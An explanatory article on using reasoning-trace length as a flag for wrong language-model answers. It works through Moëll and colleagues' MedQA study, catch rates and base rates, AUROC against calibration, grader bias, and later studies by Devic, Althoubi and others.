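# Reasoning length as a warning flag for unreliable language model answers

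## The proposal to flag long reasoning, and how to score such a flag

A large language model produces text one *token* at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. A *reasoning model* is a language model that its developers have trained to write intermediate reasoning before its final answer. The text it writes on the way is the *reasoning trace*, which the user may see in full, in summary or not at all. *Reasoning length* is the size of that trace, counted in tokens or in characters. (In English a token averages roughly four characters.)

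Traces vary greatly in length, even when one model answers questions from a single exam, and the traces for wrong answers tend to be longer. Some researchers have therefore proposed a simple *length flag*. A program counts the characters or tokens in the trace and, if the count passes a set threshold, warns the user that the answer may be unreliable.

A length flag is attractive because a language model's wrong answers usually read as smoothly as its right ones, and counting the characters in its reasoning takes almost no computation. The count requires no second model and no access to the first model's inner workings. But if the flag misses many errors, users may trust those errors more than they would have without a flag. This is *false reassurance*, unwarranted trust in an answer because no warning appeared. Anyone who builds or buys a length flag therefore needs to know both how often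 flagged answers are wrong and how often unflagged answers are wrong.

### The study behind the 5,000-character threshold

*Medical reasoning in LLMs* (Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar, 2025) offers a concrete, numerical version of the proposal. The researchers tested DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that displays its whole trace. They gave it 100 questions drawn at random from MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each question describes a patient or a piece of basic science. The prompt told the model to reason first, then reply with a single letter. The researchers stopped at 100 questions so that people could read the traces, and one of the three, a practising clinician, reviewed the mistakes.

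R1 answered 93 questions correctly and 7 incorrectly. The traces behind the correct answers averaged 3,648 characters, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of 2,132. The traces behind the wrong answers were more than twice as long on average, at 8,118 characters, with a standard deviation of 4,277.

To check whether chance could explain the gap, Moëll and colleagues ran Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal spread in the two groups. The test divides the gap by its standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary from sample to sample. The gap is 4,470 characters and the standard error works out to about 1,630, which gives the published t of −2.74 (the minus sign only reflects the order of subtraction). The p-value is 0.032, meaning that if length had nothing to do with correctness, a gap at least this large would turn up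 about 3 times in 100.

They also report an effect size, Cohen's d, of 1.93, which means the average wrong answer is nearly two standard deviations above the average correct one. That is a very large effect by the usual conventions, but the calculation doesn't suit these data well. It pools the two groups' standard deviations in proportion to group size, and 93 of the 100 answers are correct, so the pooled figure is close to the narrow spread of the correct answers. Weighting the two groups equally gives a d of about 1.3, which is still large.

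Moëll and colleagues draw three practical suggestions from these results. The first is to treat a reasoning trace of under 5,000 characters as a sign that the answer is reliable. The second is to show reasoning length prominently to clinicians as a "reverse certainty score". The third is to double-check long cases automatically by rerunning them with an added prompt telling the model that its reasoning is probably incorrect. They report no trial of any of these suggestions.

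### Counting hits and misses

A t-test compares averages, but someone deciding whether to use a flag has to deal with individual answers. Two groups can have very different averages while many individual answers still fall on the wrong side of the threshold. Moëll and colleagues do not report how many of the 7 wrong answers or the 93 correct ones exceeded 5,000 characters, so the figures below are approximated from the published averages and standard deviations. They have released R1's outputs, so an exact count is possible and should replace these figures once someone makes it.

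The approximation is that lengths in each group follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. This suits lengths because they cannot be negative and have a long tail of large values. For a group with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the logarithm has variance $\sigma^2=\ln(1+s^2/m^2)$ and mean $\mu=\ln m-\sigma^2/2$. The correct answers have $\mu=8.06$ and $\sigma=0.54$, and the wrong ones have $\mu=8.88$ and $\sigma=0.49$. The logarithm of 5,000 is 8.52, which is 0.85 standard deviations above the mean of the correct group and 0.73 below the mean of the wrong group. So about 20% of correct answers and about 77% of wrong answers exceed the threshold.

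A bell curve fitted to the same numbers puts 77% of the wrong answers above the threshold, as before, and 26% of the correct ones. It also implies that about 4% of correct answers have traces of negative length, which is a fair reason to prefer the lognormal. The lognormal curve for correct answers peaks near 2,350 characters and the study's histogram peaks at around 2,000, so the fit looks tolerable, but the false alarm figure could still be off by several percentage points.

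Applied to the 100 answers, the approximation gives these expected counts (hence the fractions of an answer):

| | Flagged (5,000 characters or more) | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 5.4 | 1.6 | 7 |
| Correct answers | 18.3 | 74.7 | 93 |
| Total | 23.7 | 76.3 | 100 |

This table gives four measures. Two divide a cell by its row total, and two divide a cell by its column total. Most confusion about warning systems comes from mistaking one kind for the other.

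| Measure | What it is | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate (sensitivity) | share of wrong answers that receive a flag | 5.4 / 7 = 77% |
| False alarm rate (one minus specificity) | share of correct answers that receive a flag | 18.3 / 93 = 20% |
| Flag precision (positive predictive value) | share of flagged answers that are wrong | 5.4 / 23.7 = 23% |
| Unflagged error rate | share of unflagged answers that are wrong | 1.6 / 76.3 = 2% |

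The catch rate and the false alarm rate describe the flag's performance to its builder, who already knows which answers are right. A clinician sees only whether an answer is flagged and wants to know how likely it is to be wrong. Flag precision and the unflagged error rate measure that likelihood for flagged and unflagged answers, respectively.

On these numbers, a little under a quarter of flagged answers are wrong. The flag catches 77% of errors, but correct answers outnumber wrong ones by 13 to 1, so flagging even a modest share of them produces more false alarms than caught errors. Unflagged answers are wrong about 2% of the time, against 7% for all answers. That improvement is the best argument for the threshold, though it still leaves between one and two unflagged wrong answers in every hundred questions.

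Plain accuracy would be a poor way to score the same flag, because when errors are rare, a flag that never appears gets a high score. If every flagged wrong answer and every unflagged correct answer counts as a success, the flag succeeds on 80 answers out of 100. A flag that never appears is useless, but it succeeds on 93, because 93 of the answers are correct.

Flag precision also matters for the proposal to rerun long cases automatically. If 23% of flagged answers are wrong, a prompt telling the model that its reasoning is probably incorrect is false about three times in four. A rerun can repair a wrong answer or spoil a right one, and the table has 18.3 right answers at risk for every 5.4 wrong ones that might improve. If reruns repaired half of the flagged errors, they would have to spoil fewer than about 15% of the flagged correct answers to improve the total. Reruns might stay below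 that limit, but nobody can tell from the length data, and a model told it is probably wrong seems rather likely to change its answer.

### The same flag on easier and harder questions

R1 was wrong on 7% of this exam. The share of answers that are wrong before anyone looks at a flag is the *base rate* of error, and it differs from model to model and from task to task. Flag precision and the unflagged error rate both depend on it heavily. Write $p$ for the base rate, $C$ for the catch rate and $F$ for the false alarm rate. Then

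$$\text{flag precision}=\frac{pC}{pC+(1-p)F}$$

$$\text{unflagged error rate}=\frac{p(1-C)}{p(1-C)+(1-p)(1-F)}$$

Now keep the catch rate at 77% and the false alarm rate at 20%, and change only how often the model is wrong. For 1,000 answers (computed from the unrounded rates):

| Base rate of error | Wrong answers flagged | Wrong answers missed | Correct answers flagged | Flag precision | Unflagged error rate |
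|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15 | 5 | 193 | 7% | 0.6% |
| 7% (R1 on these questions) | 54 | 16 | 183 | 23% | 2.1% |
| 30% | 230 | 70 | 138 | 63% | 11% |

With a model that is wrong 2% of the time, the flag appears on about 208 answers, of which 193 are correct. A clinician who checks each flagged answer will find a mistake about once in fourteen tries, and may well soon stop checking. With a model that is wrong 30% of the time, most flagged answers are wrong, but so are about one in nine of the unflagged answers. Although the flag and threshold are the same, anyone who had learned on the easier exam that short reasoning meant a reliable answer would now be badly misled.

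This calculation is easier to do in one's head if the base rate is expressed as the odds of a wrong answer to a right one. A flag multiplies those odds by $C/F$, which is about 3.9 here, and the absence of a flag multiplies them by $(1-C)/(1-F)$, about 0.29. At a 7% base rate, the odds of error start at 7 to 93, and a flag raises them to about 27 to 93, which is the 23% in the table. A figure such as "unflagged answers are 98% reliable" combines the flag's multiplier with the starting odds in one setting, so it doesn't apply to settings with a different base rate.

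Holding the two rates fixed simplifies the calculation but is probably too generous to the flag. Harder questions also make a model write more before its correct answers, so a threshold that gives 20% false alarms on one exam could give far more on another. The base-rate effect would remain even if the two rates never changed.

### Ranking well and being calibrated

All four measures depend on the threshold. Under the same lognormal curves, lowering the threshold to 4,000 characters raises the catch rate to 88% and the false alarm rate to 33%, while raising it to 8,000 cuts them to 41% and 4%. Comparing reasoning length with another warning signal at one arbitrary threshold each would be unfair to one of them, so researchers want a measure that covers every threshold.

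The usual score for such a flag is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The curve plots the catch rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold varies. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With 7 wrong and 93 correct answers, there are 651 pairs of one wrong and one correct answer, and the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the wrong answer has the longer trace (ties count as half). Under the lognormal approximation, it is about 0.87 for this study.

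AUROC depends only on the order of the lengths, so doubling every length or taking its logarithm leaves it unchanged. It also doesn't depend on the base rate, so it is 0.87 in all three rows of the table above, although flag precision ranges from 7% to 63%. AUROC is therefore convenient for comparing signals but quite unhelpful to a clinician deciding what to do about a particular flag.

*Calibration* is a separate property, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a calibrated system gives 80% confidence to a large batch of answers, 80% of them are right. One common source of such probabilities is *verbalized confidence*, the confidence a model states in words or numbers when asked. The standard measure of miscalibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap between average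 confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers.

A system can rank answers perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Suppose a model gives six correct answers, each with 95% stated confidence, and four wrong answers, each with 90%. Every wrong answer has lower confidence than every correct one, so the AUROC is 1. But the gap between confidence and accuracy is 5 points in the upper bin and 90 points in the lower one, so the ECE is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 90 = 39 points. Anyone who trusted the stated confidence would accept all four wrong answers, whereas a threshold at 92% would separate them from the correct ones.

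Conversely, a model that states 60% confidence on all ten of those answers has an ECE of zero, because 60% of them are correct, but an AUROC of 0.5, because identical confidence scores don't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

Reasoning length can rank answers by how likely they are to be right, but it doesn't give the probability that an answer is right. The term "reverse certainty score" therefore slightly overstates what a raw length, such as 6,200 characters, provides. Converting length to probability requires a set of answers whose correctness is already known. The worked table gives a crude conversion, in which flagged answers are right 77% of the time and unflagged ones 98%. If the approximation holds, those two figures would be calibrated for this model on similar questions. On questions where the model is wrong 30% of the time, the true figures would be 37% and 89%,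 so the conversion would be wrong even though the ranking was just as good.

### What seven errors can support

Moëll and colleagues list as limitations that they used a single dataset, a single model and a single medical expert to judge the reasoning. For the length threshold, the most serious limitation is the small number of errors. The study has only 7 errors in 100 questions, and all its evidence about the length of wrong answers comes from those 7.

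The approximation implies a catch rate of about 5 in 7, meaning that about 5 of the 7 wrong answers exceeded 5,000 characters. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with an observed count. For 5 out of 7, it runs from roughly 29% to 96%, so the flag could miss most errors or almost none. The false alarm rate is more precise because it is based on 93 correct answers, of which 18 were flagged, giving an interval of roughly 12% to 29%. The unflagged error rate, which matters most for false reassurance, would be based on about 2 errors among 77 unflagged answers. Its interval runs from 0.3% to 9%, and the upper end is higher than the 7% error rate for all the answers together.

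The gap in average length is just as uncertain. About 98% of the uncertainty in the t-test comes from the seven wrong answers, and the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 500 to about 8,400 characters. The AUROC of 0.87 has an interval from about 0.70 to 1, by a standard approximation. The study therefore gives decent evidence that wrong answers came with longer traces on this exam, but very little evidence about how much longer they were.

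Moëll and colleagues give 5,000 characters as an example threshold and do not explain how they chose it. It is a round number between the two averages, and they already had the same 100 answers when they proposed it. A threshold chosen after seeing the lengths will usually look better on those answers than on new ones, because the choice can reflect chance features of the sample. Chance has a large effect here because there are only seven errors, so each one caught or missed changes the catch rate by 14 percentage points. The usual remedy is to set the threshold on one set of answers and score it on another, but 100 questions are too few to split.

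One of the seven errors also fits the theory poorly. The question concerned a three-week-old infant with bilious vomiting. R1's trace reached the correct option, an abnormal migration of part of the pancreas, but the model then output the letter for a different option. Moëll and colleagues cite this mismatch as a reason to show clinicians the trace alongside the answer. A flag should catch the error, but it is hard to read it as a case of long reasoning that led to a wrong conclusion.

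The catch rate also treats every error alike, though some were more dangerous than others. Moëll and colleagues rated two of the seven as high risk: the infant, and a man with a leg that was losing its blood supply, for whom R1 chose surgery without first giving heparin, an anticoagulant. They rated a mix-up about the kinetics of an enzyme as low risk, since no bedside decision depends on it. If one or two errors did fall under 5,000 characters, it matters a great deal which ones, and we can't tell that from the published averages.

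The threshold may not apply to other models or tasks. A character count reflects how much one model writes, and another model may need twice as much text, or half as much, for the same question. Different models can also get different questions wrong. When Moëll and colleagues gave the seven failed questions to ChatGPT-4o and asked it to reason step by step, it answered six correctly. They do not report the lengths of its reasoning, so it is unclear whether any threshold would have worked for that model.

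The exam format also limits how far the result applies to questions from clinicians. MedQA supplies candidate answers, and the model spends part of a trace working through them one by one. A clinician's own question has no list of options and may not have a single correct answer. The 100 questions also covered 30 specialties, and the largest, neurology, had only 12 questions, too few to tell whether long traces indicate errors or just certain kinds of question.

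Even so, the proposal is easy to test, and the first result is encouraging. A proper test would need about 70 wrong answers to estimate a catch rate near 77% to within 10 percentage points either way. A model that is wrong 7% of the time would have to answer close to 1,000 questions to produce that many.

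## Testing whether length separates right answers from wrong ones

The study by Moëll and colleagues had only seven wrong answers, so the AUROC of reasoning length could be anywhere between about 0.70 and 1. Anyone building a length flag needs a larger test, on the model and the kind of question the flag will be used for. The builder gives the model several hundred questions with known answers, using the same prompt as the finished product, and saves the length of each trace. A grader marks each final answer right or wrong, and the builder computes the AUROC from the lengths and the marks.

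It is easy to follow these steps and still get a misleading number.

### Pooled tasks, missing answers and repeated questions

The builder should compute the AUROC separately for each task and each model. Suppose a test mixes 500 easy questions, of which the model gets 10% wrong, with 500 hard ones, of which it gets half wrong. Every trace on a hard question is longer than every trace on an easy one, but within each set length is unrelated to correctness. The pooled AUROC is 0.74 only because the hard set produces both the longer traces and most of the errors. The flag would do no better than chance for users who ask only hard questions.

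Missing answers can also make length look like a better warning flag than it is. Developers usually cap the number of tokens a model may write, and a trace that hits the cap often stops before any answer. Graders count that as wrong, which adds errors whose traces are about as long as possible. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, set a generous cap of 32,768 tokens, yet Qwen3-8B still gave no answer on about 8% of its attempts at AIME, a US mathematics competition. It failed on 28% of attempts overall, so more than a quarter of its "wrong answers" were missing answers. If length separated the other errors from the right answers with an AUROC of 0.80, and the missing answers all had longer traces than any right answer, including them would raise the AUROC to about 0.86. Missing answers are easy to detect without a flag, so they should be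 counted separately.

The AUROC also needs a confidence interval. The usual method is the bootstrap, which draws questions at random from the test set, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original, and then recomputes the AUROC. The middle 95% of the results from a few thousand repeats forms the interval. Its width depends mostly on the number of wrong answers. For an AUROC near 0.80, a standard approximation gives about ±0.08 with 50 wrong answers among 500, and about ±0.04 with 150 among 1,000.

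Repeated attempts at the same question add less evidence than attempts at new questions, because a model tends to fail the same questions repeatedly. Althoubi had Qwen3-8B attempt each of the 500 competition mathematics problems in MATH-500 eight times. About 170 of the 4,000 attempts were wrong, but the model failed only 25 problems more than once. A bootstrap on such data has to resample whole problems, as Althoubi's does, because resampling single attempts would make the confidence interval far too narrow.

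### Graders that favour some lengths

A program can grade multiple-choice answers by comparing letters. Builders often grade free-text answers with an automatic score such as ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares, in order, with a reference answer. The common F1 version also penalises extra words, so a correct three-sentence answer can fail when the reference answer is two words long.

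Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out how grading errors affect an AUROC. Errors unrelated to the warning signal add noise and at worst pull the AUROC towards 0.5. But if the signal is length and the grader tends to wrongly mark long answers as incorrect, the AUROC is inflated because length also predicts the grader's mistakes.

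Suppose there are 1,000 answers, half long and half short, with 100 wrong answers in each half. Length doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones here, so a perfect grader would give an AUROC of 0.5. If the grader also fails one in five of the correct long answers, it marks 180 long answers and 100 short ones as wrong. These errors alone raise the AUROC to 0.60.

Santilli and colleagues compared seven graders on four datasets and four models. Answer length looked competitive with established measures of uncertainty when the graders compared wording or numerical summaries of meaning, but it came last when a second language model judged whether the answer was right. The language-model judges also agreed best with the people who labelled 450 of the answers. Santilli and colleagues therefore recommend such judges, provided that someone checks them against human labels before using them on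 a new task.

They studied the length of answers, though, whereas a length flag measures the length of the reasoning trace. A grader given only the final answer cannot penalise a long trace directly, but the distortion can still occur if the grader is given the whole output or if long traces tend to end in long answers. Grading by comparing letters or numbers prevents most of the distortion, but not all. On MMLU-Pro, a ten-option exam, about 5% of responses from the model Gemma-3-12B gave a value instead of an option letter. Althoubi's grader scored these as wrong, and they tended to be long (the correlation with length was 0.475), which makes length look slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones than it is.

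### Six reasoning models on ten datasets

Devic, Peale and colleagues ran this kind of test on a large scale in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (2025), which they presented at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. They tested six reasoning models, all descended from Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. Four have 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and two have 7 billion. Because Qwen2.5 itself is available, they could compare the length signal before and after reasoning training.

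The test used 1,000 questions from each of ten datasets. Eight are multiple choice, and two, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, ask for short free answers. A language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, graded the answers. This is not ideal, because some of the tested models were derived directly from it, but the answers are too short for their length to affect the grading much.

The table compares Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with two reasoning models, OpenThinker2-32B and Skywork-OR1-32B. The accuracies come from a separate run with a different prompt.

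| Dataset | Accuracy of OpenThinker2 | Length AUROC, Qwen2.5-Instruct | Length AUROC, OpenThinker2 | Length AUROC, Skywork-OR1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 90% | 0.606 | 0.787 | 0.727 |
| MedQA (medical exam) | 84% | 0.600 | 0.795 | 0.781 |
| SciQ (simple science) | 84% | 0.621 | 0.749 | 0.696 |
| TriviaQA (trivia, free answers) | 78% | 0.697 | 0.810 | 0.785 |
| MMLU-Pro without mathematics | 73% | 0.601 | 0.785 | 0.768 |
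| FolkTexts (guessing income from census data) | 72% | 0.554 | 0.643 | 0.541 |
| MedMCQA (clinical exam) | 67% | 0.574 | 0.666 | 0.668 |
| MediQ (patient cases with few facts) | 62% | 0.570 | 0.681 | 0.705 |
| NonambigQA (factual, free answers) | 54% | 0.589 | 0.746 | 0.704 |
| SuperGPQA (hard questions across disciplines) | 46% | 0.535 | 0.616 | 0.558 |
| Average | 71% | 0.595 | 0.728 | 0.693 |

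For OpenThinker2, the wrong answer has the longer trace in about 73% of pairs on average. The tables don't include confidence intervals, but the same approximation as before gives about 0.75 to 0.84 for MedQA and 0.58 to 0.65 for SuperGPQA. These ranges don't overlap, so the difference between the two datasets is real. For Skywork-OR1, trace length separates right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance on FolkTexts and SuperGPQA.

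The wording of the prompt can matter, so it is a good idea to test with the prompt the product will use. One of the reasoning models Devic and colleagues tested, iw-SFT, had an average AUROC of 0.756 with a prompt that asked for confidence in words and 0.703 with one that asked for its five best guesses. The effect was smaller for three others, each with 32 billion parameters, when the prompt asked only for an answer and not for confidence. Their average AUROC changed by no more than 0.005.

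The signal is weak before reasoning training, but Devic and colleagues overstate this a little when they call it absent. With the five-guesses prompt, length reached 0.759 on TriviaQA for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, as good as many of the figures for reasoning models.

### Where the model is often wrong

Length tends to separate right answers from wrong ones less well where accuracy is low. Across the ten rows for OpenThinker2, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC is about 0.7. Devic and colleagues caution that length may be a poor signal where a model gets most questions wrong, which is where users most need a warning.

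Guessing explains part of the decline. On a four-option exam, a model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of the answers right, and nothing it writes can distinguish a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Althoubi turns this into a ceiling on the AUROC. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy and $c$ the chance of a lucky guess, and assume that the model either knows an answer or guesses at random. It then knows a fraction $K=(a-c)/(1-c)$ of the answers, and the best possible AUROC is

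$$\frac{K}{a}+\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(1-K)c}{a}.$$

The first term covers right answers that were not guesses, which a perfect signal would rank as safer than every wrong answer. The second covers lucky guesses, which no signal can separate from wrong answers better than chance. Gemma-3-12B scored 38.6% on GPQA-Diamond, a four-option set of graduate-level science questions, so its AUROC ceiling is 0.735. Qwen3-8B with reasoning scored 62.9%, so its ceiling is 0.902. An AUROC of 0.65 would be respectable for Gemma-3-12B but poor for Qwen3-8B.

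This fits the NonambigQA row. OpenThinker2 gets nearly half of those questions wrong but has no options to guess from, and length still reaches 0.746. But Devic and colleagues also found that length did worse on the hardest levels of a mathematics dataset without answer options, so guessing isn't the whole explanation.

### Higher figures on mathematics

Althoubi tested eight model configurations on 1,171 problems from five benchmarks. Each configuration attempted every problem eight times, for 74,944 samples in all. Four of the configurations are Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, each with its reasoning mode on and off. Two more are reasoning models from the Olmo-3 family, and the last two are Gemma-3 models from Google, which Althoubi describes as having had no reasoning training. For a model that writes no separate trace, length means the length of the whole output. The graders compared numbers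 or option letters.

The AUROC of length ranged from 0.757 to 0.965 on the three open-ended mathematics sets (MATH-500, AIME and AMC) and from 0.521 to 0.798 on the two multiple-choice sets (GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro). On mathematics, length still separated right answers from wrong ones when accuracy was low. The four configurations without reasoning solved only about 19% to 24% of AIME attempts, but their AUROC on that set was at least 0.757.

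| Model | Reasoning | Length AUROC on MATH-500 | Length AUROC on the other four sets, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | no | 0.929 | 0.709 |
| Olmo-3-Think-7B | yes | 0.897 | 0.736 |
| Gemma-3-12B | no | 0.893 | 0.713 |
| Qwen3-8B | on | 0.868 | 0.739 |
| Qwen3-32B | on | 0.865 | 0.754 |
| Olmo-3-Think-32B | yes | 0.857 | 0.778 |
| Qwen3-32B | off | 0.854 | 0.727 |
| Qwen3-8B | off | 0.838 | 0.727 |

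(The last column comes from subtracting the gaps that Althoubi publishes from the MATH-500 figures.)

### Reasoning training or answer format?

Devic and colleagues conclude that reasoning training "fundamentally alters" the relationship between length and correctness. Althoubi disagrees, because length separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well on MATH-500 with reasoning (an average score of 0.872) and without it (0.878), and a Gemma-3 model scored highest. Althoubi had predicted in writing that reasoning would strengthen the signal, and reports that the prediction failed. Althoubi argues that answer format matters instead. Length works well on open-ended problems, where it varies a lot with difficulty, and less well on multiple-choice and knowledge questions, where it barely varies.

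Both sets of numbers can be right because they describe different tasks. An ordinary model can answer a factual question with very little working, so the length of its response is a weak sign of whether the answer is right until the model is trained to reason at length first. On mathematics problems, the same model writes out its working even without that training. Gemma-3-27B averaged 771 tokens on MATH-500 and 1,911 on the harder AIME. Reasoning training therefore seems likely to make length a useful signal on tasks where it wasn't one before, and to add little where the signal was already strong.

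Althoubi's results lend this some support. On the four benchmarks other than MATH-500, every configuration with reasoning scored higher than every one without it, averaging about 0.75 compared with 0.72. The gap is small but in the direction Devic and colleagues would expect.

The MATH-500 comparison is also less precise than three decimal places suggest, because the reasoning models make few errors there, and those come from few problems. If Qwen3-8B's errors amount to about 30 independent ones, its AUROC of 0.868 is uncertain by about 0.08 either way, which is nearly as wide as the whole range in that column. Nobody has detected a difference on MATH-500, but a moderate advantage for either side would be easy to miss.

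Althoubi's explanation in terms of answer format also has problems. All three of the open-ended sets are mathematics, and neither of the multiple-choice sets is purely mathematical, so the subject could matter as much as the format. Length also varies on multiple-choice questions. Even the correct answers in Moëll and colleagues' MedQA traces differed widely in length. Two of Devic and colleagues' ten datasets have no answer options. Althoubi says that the multiple-choice range of 0.521 to 0.798 contains everything Devic and colleagues report. That is true of their averages but not of individual datasets, where length reached 0.851 on TriviaQA.

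A cleaner experiment would give a model the same mathematics problems with and without answer options, both before and after reasoning training. Whatever the result, a builder could not use a figure of 0.9 from mathematics to predict how well a flag will work on medical or legal questions.

### Back to medical questions

*The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios* (Bajwa, Hoyt and colleagues, 2026) tested R1 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 162 medical cases from MMLU-Pro, once with answer options and once without. R1 answered 86.4% correctly with options and 80.9% without, and Gemini 90.7% and 88.9%. According to the abstract, incorrect answers typically involved longer reasoning chains, which seems at first to confirm the original clinical finding.

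This is weak support for a length flag. Bajwa and colleagues asked each model to explain its answer and counted the steps in that explanation, not in the reasoning trace, so a "long chain" means many numbered steps in the visible reply. They publish no comparison of step counts for right and wrong answers, only examples, such as a surgical question on which R1 took 56 steps to reach a wrong conclusion. Even the overall counts are uncertain, because R1's average on questions without options is 13.1 steps in the abstract but 10.7 in the results table.

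Bajwa and colleagues also found overlong or circular reasoning among R1's errors but none among Gemini's. They judged 17 of Gemini's 18 errors on questions without answer options to be clinically reasonable answers that differed from the official key. If they are right, a grader that follows the key marks many good answers as wrong, and any AUROC computed from those labels would be a poor measure of how well length identifies real mistakes.

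The three medical datasets that Devic and colleagues used are a better check. One of them, MedQA, is the collection that Moëll and colleagues drew on, and OpenThinker2 was trained on reasoning traces from R1. On MedQA, the length of OpenThinker2's reasoning separates right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.795, compared with the estimate of 0.87 from R1's hundred questions. The AUROC is 0.666 on MedMCQA and 0.681 on MediQ, where the model is given only the first three facts of each case.

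These differences matter in practice. If the logarithms of length follow two equally wide bell curves, one for right answers and one for wrong ones, a threshold that flags 20% of right answers catches 77% of wrong answers at an AUROC of 0.87, 63% at 0.795, and only a little over 40% at the MedMCQA and MediQ figures. Wrong answers on medical exams still tend to come with longer traces, as in the original finding, but at these AUROCs the two groups overlap heavily. On cases with missing information, which are probably closer to what clinicians face, a flag like this would miss more than half of the errors.

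### Long answers, agents and larger models

All these AUROCs come from questions with short, checkable answers. The nearest evidence for long answers comes from *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025), in which ten models were asked to prove 200 mathematical statements. For the four models that showed their reasoning, the paper compared average reasoning length with average accuracy in each branch of mathematics. It found no clear correlation, although longer reasoning often went with lower accuracy. Because this comparison is between branches, failed proofs within a single branch, such as geometry, could still have longer reasoning than successful ones.

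Their work also shows how much harder the grading becomes. Three language-model judges graded the same set of proofs by the January 2025 version of R1 and passed 14%, 29% and 33.5% of them. The strictest judge agreed well with human graders on a sample of 240 proofs (a correlation of 0.88), and its disagreements often came from failing a proof that used an advanced theorem without proving it. A builder who tests a length flag on long answers could easily get three different AUROCs from three judges, and would need human labels to choose between them.

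There is also little evidence on large models. Devic and colleagues and Althoubi report length AUROCs only for models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the strongest commercial models of late 2026 may behave differently. Stronger models are harder to test because they make fewer errors. A model that is right 98% of the time has to answer 2,500 questions to produce 50 wrong answers.

None of these studies measures length on agent tasks either, in which a model works towards a goal over many steps, running programs or searching for information. The record of such a task mixes the model's reasoning with the output of its tools, so a builder would first have to decide what to count. A record may also be long only because the task was long, so the builder would have to compare successful and failed attempts at the same task.

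## Why wrong answers tend to have longer reasoning

An AUROC measures how well length separates right answers from wrong ones on one set of questions, but it doesn't indicate which errors a length flag will miss on the next set. That depends on why wrong answers have longer reasoning. Hard questions may need more steps, models may hesitate when they are uncertain, a common training method may favour long wrong answers, and models may write a lot of text that doesn't help. Each of these causes would make the flag fail in different cases.

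### Hard questions and long attempts

The simplest explanation is that hard questions produce both longer reasoning and more errors, so the two can occur together even if longer reasoning does not itself cause errors. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, found that solution length tracks a problem's general difficulty, even among problems the model answered correctly. A flag based on length would therefore raise false alarms on hard problems that the model got right.

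Difficulty does not appear to fully explain why wrong answers tend to have longer reasoning. Devic and colleagues tested OpenThinker2 on 10,000 problems from DeepMath, a mathematics collection sorted by difficulty. Within each difficulty level, including the hardest, reasoning length separated right and wrong answers better than chance. However, another language model, GPT-4o, rated the difficulty, so problems on the same level may still differ in how hard they are for OpenThinker2.

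A stricter test compares repeated attempts at the same question, which holds difficulty constant. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) had four reasoning models attempt 90 competition mathematics problems and the 198 science questions in GPQA-Diamond, 20 times each. For each question, they selected the attempts with the shortest and longest traces, and one at random. They left out attempts that ran out of tokens, so missing answers don't inflate the result.

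| Model | Mathematics: shortest | Mathematics: random | Mathematics: longest | GPQA: shortest | GPQA: random | GPQA: longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LN-Super-49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% | 69.1% | 65.1% | 57.6% |
| R1-32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% | 64.7% | 62.5% | 57.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% | 64.7% | 63.7% | 54.5% |
| R1-670B | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% | 75.8% | 76.2% | 63.1% |

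The longest attempt is less accurate than a random one in every row, by 5 to 19 percentage points. The shortest attempt is usually more accurate than a random one, but outside the first row the gain is at most about 5 points, and on GPQA it is close to zero. An unusually long attempt is therefore a better reason to distrust an answer than an unusually short one is to trust it, which is a drawback because the flag's main danger is false reassurance.

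Other studies find the same pattern among answers to the same question. *Re²* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) drew 128 responses per problem from two small models and found that accuracy fell as length rose, both across the whole set and on individual problems. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (Feng, Kempe and colleagues, 2025) took 16 traces per question from ten models and subtracted each question's average length and accuracy before computing correlations. For most models, longer traces still tended to be less accurate, most consistently on the harder mathematics questions.

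Wrong answers don't always have longer reasoning. On the hardest third of the GPQA questions, Hassid and colleagues found that correct attempts were as long as wrong ones, or slightly longer. This may be because some correct answers were lucky guesses after a long, fruitless search. Programming may also be an exception. *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025) found that on hard tasks, the number of reasoning steps correlated positively with success for some models, as high as 0.79 for one of them.

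Reasoning length varies both between questions and between attempts at the same question, and in one small model it varies by about the same amount in each case. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, measured the spread of lengths as a fraction of the average length. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on R1's traces, the spread was 0.50 between the averages for different questions and 0.45 between attempts at the same question.

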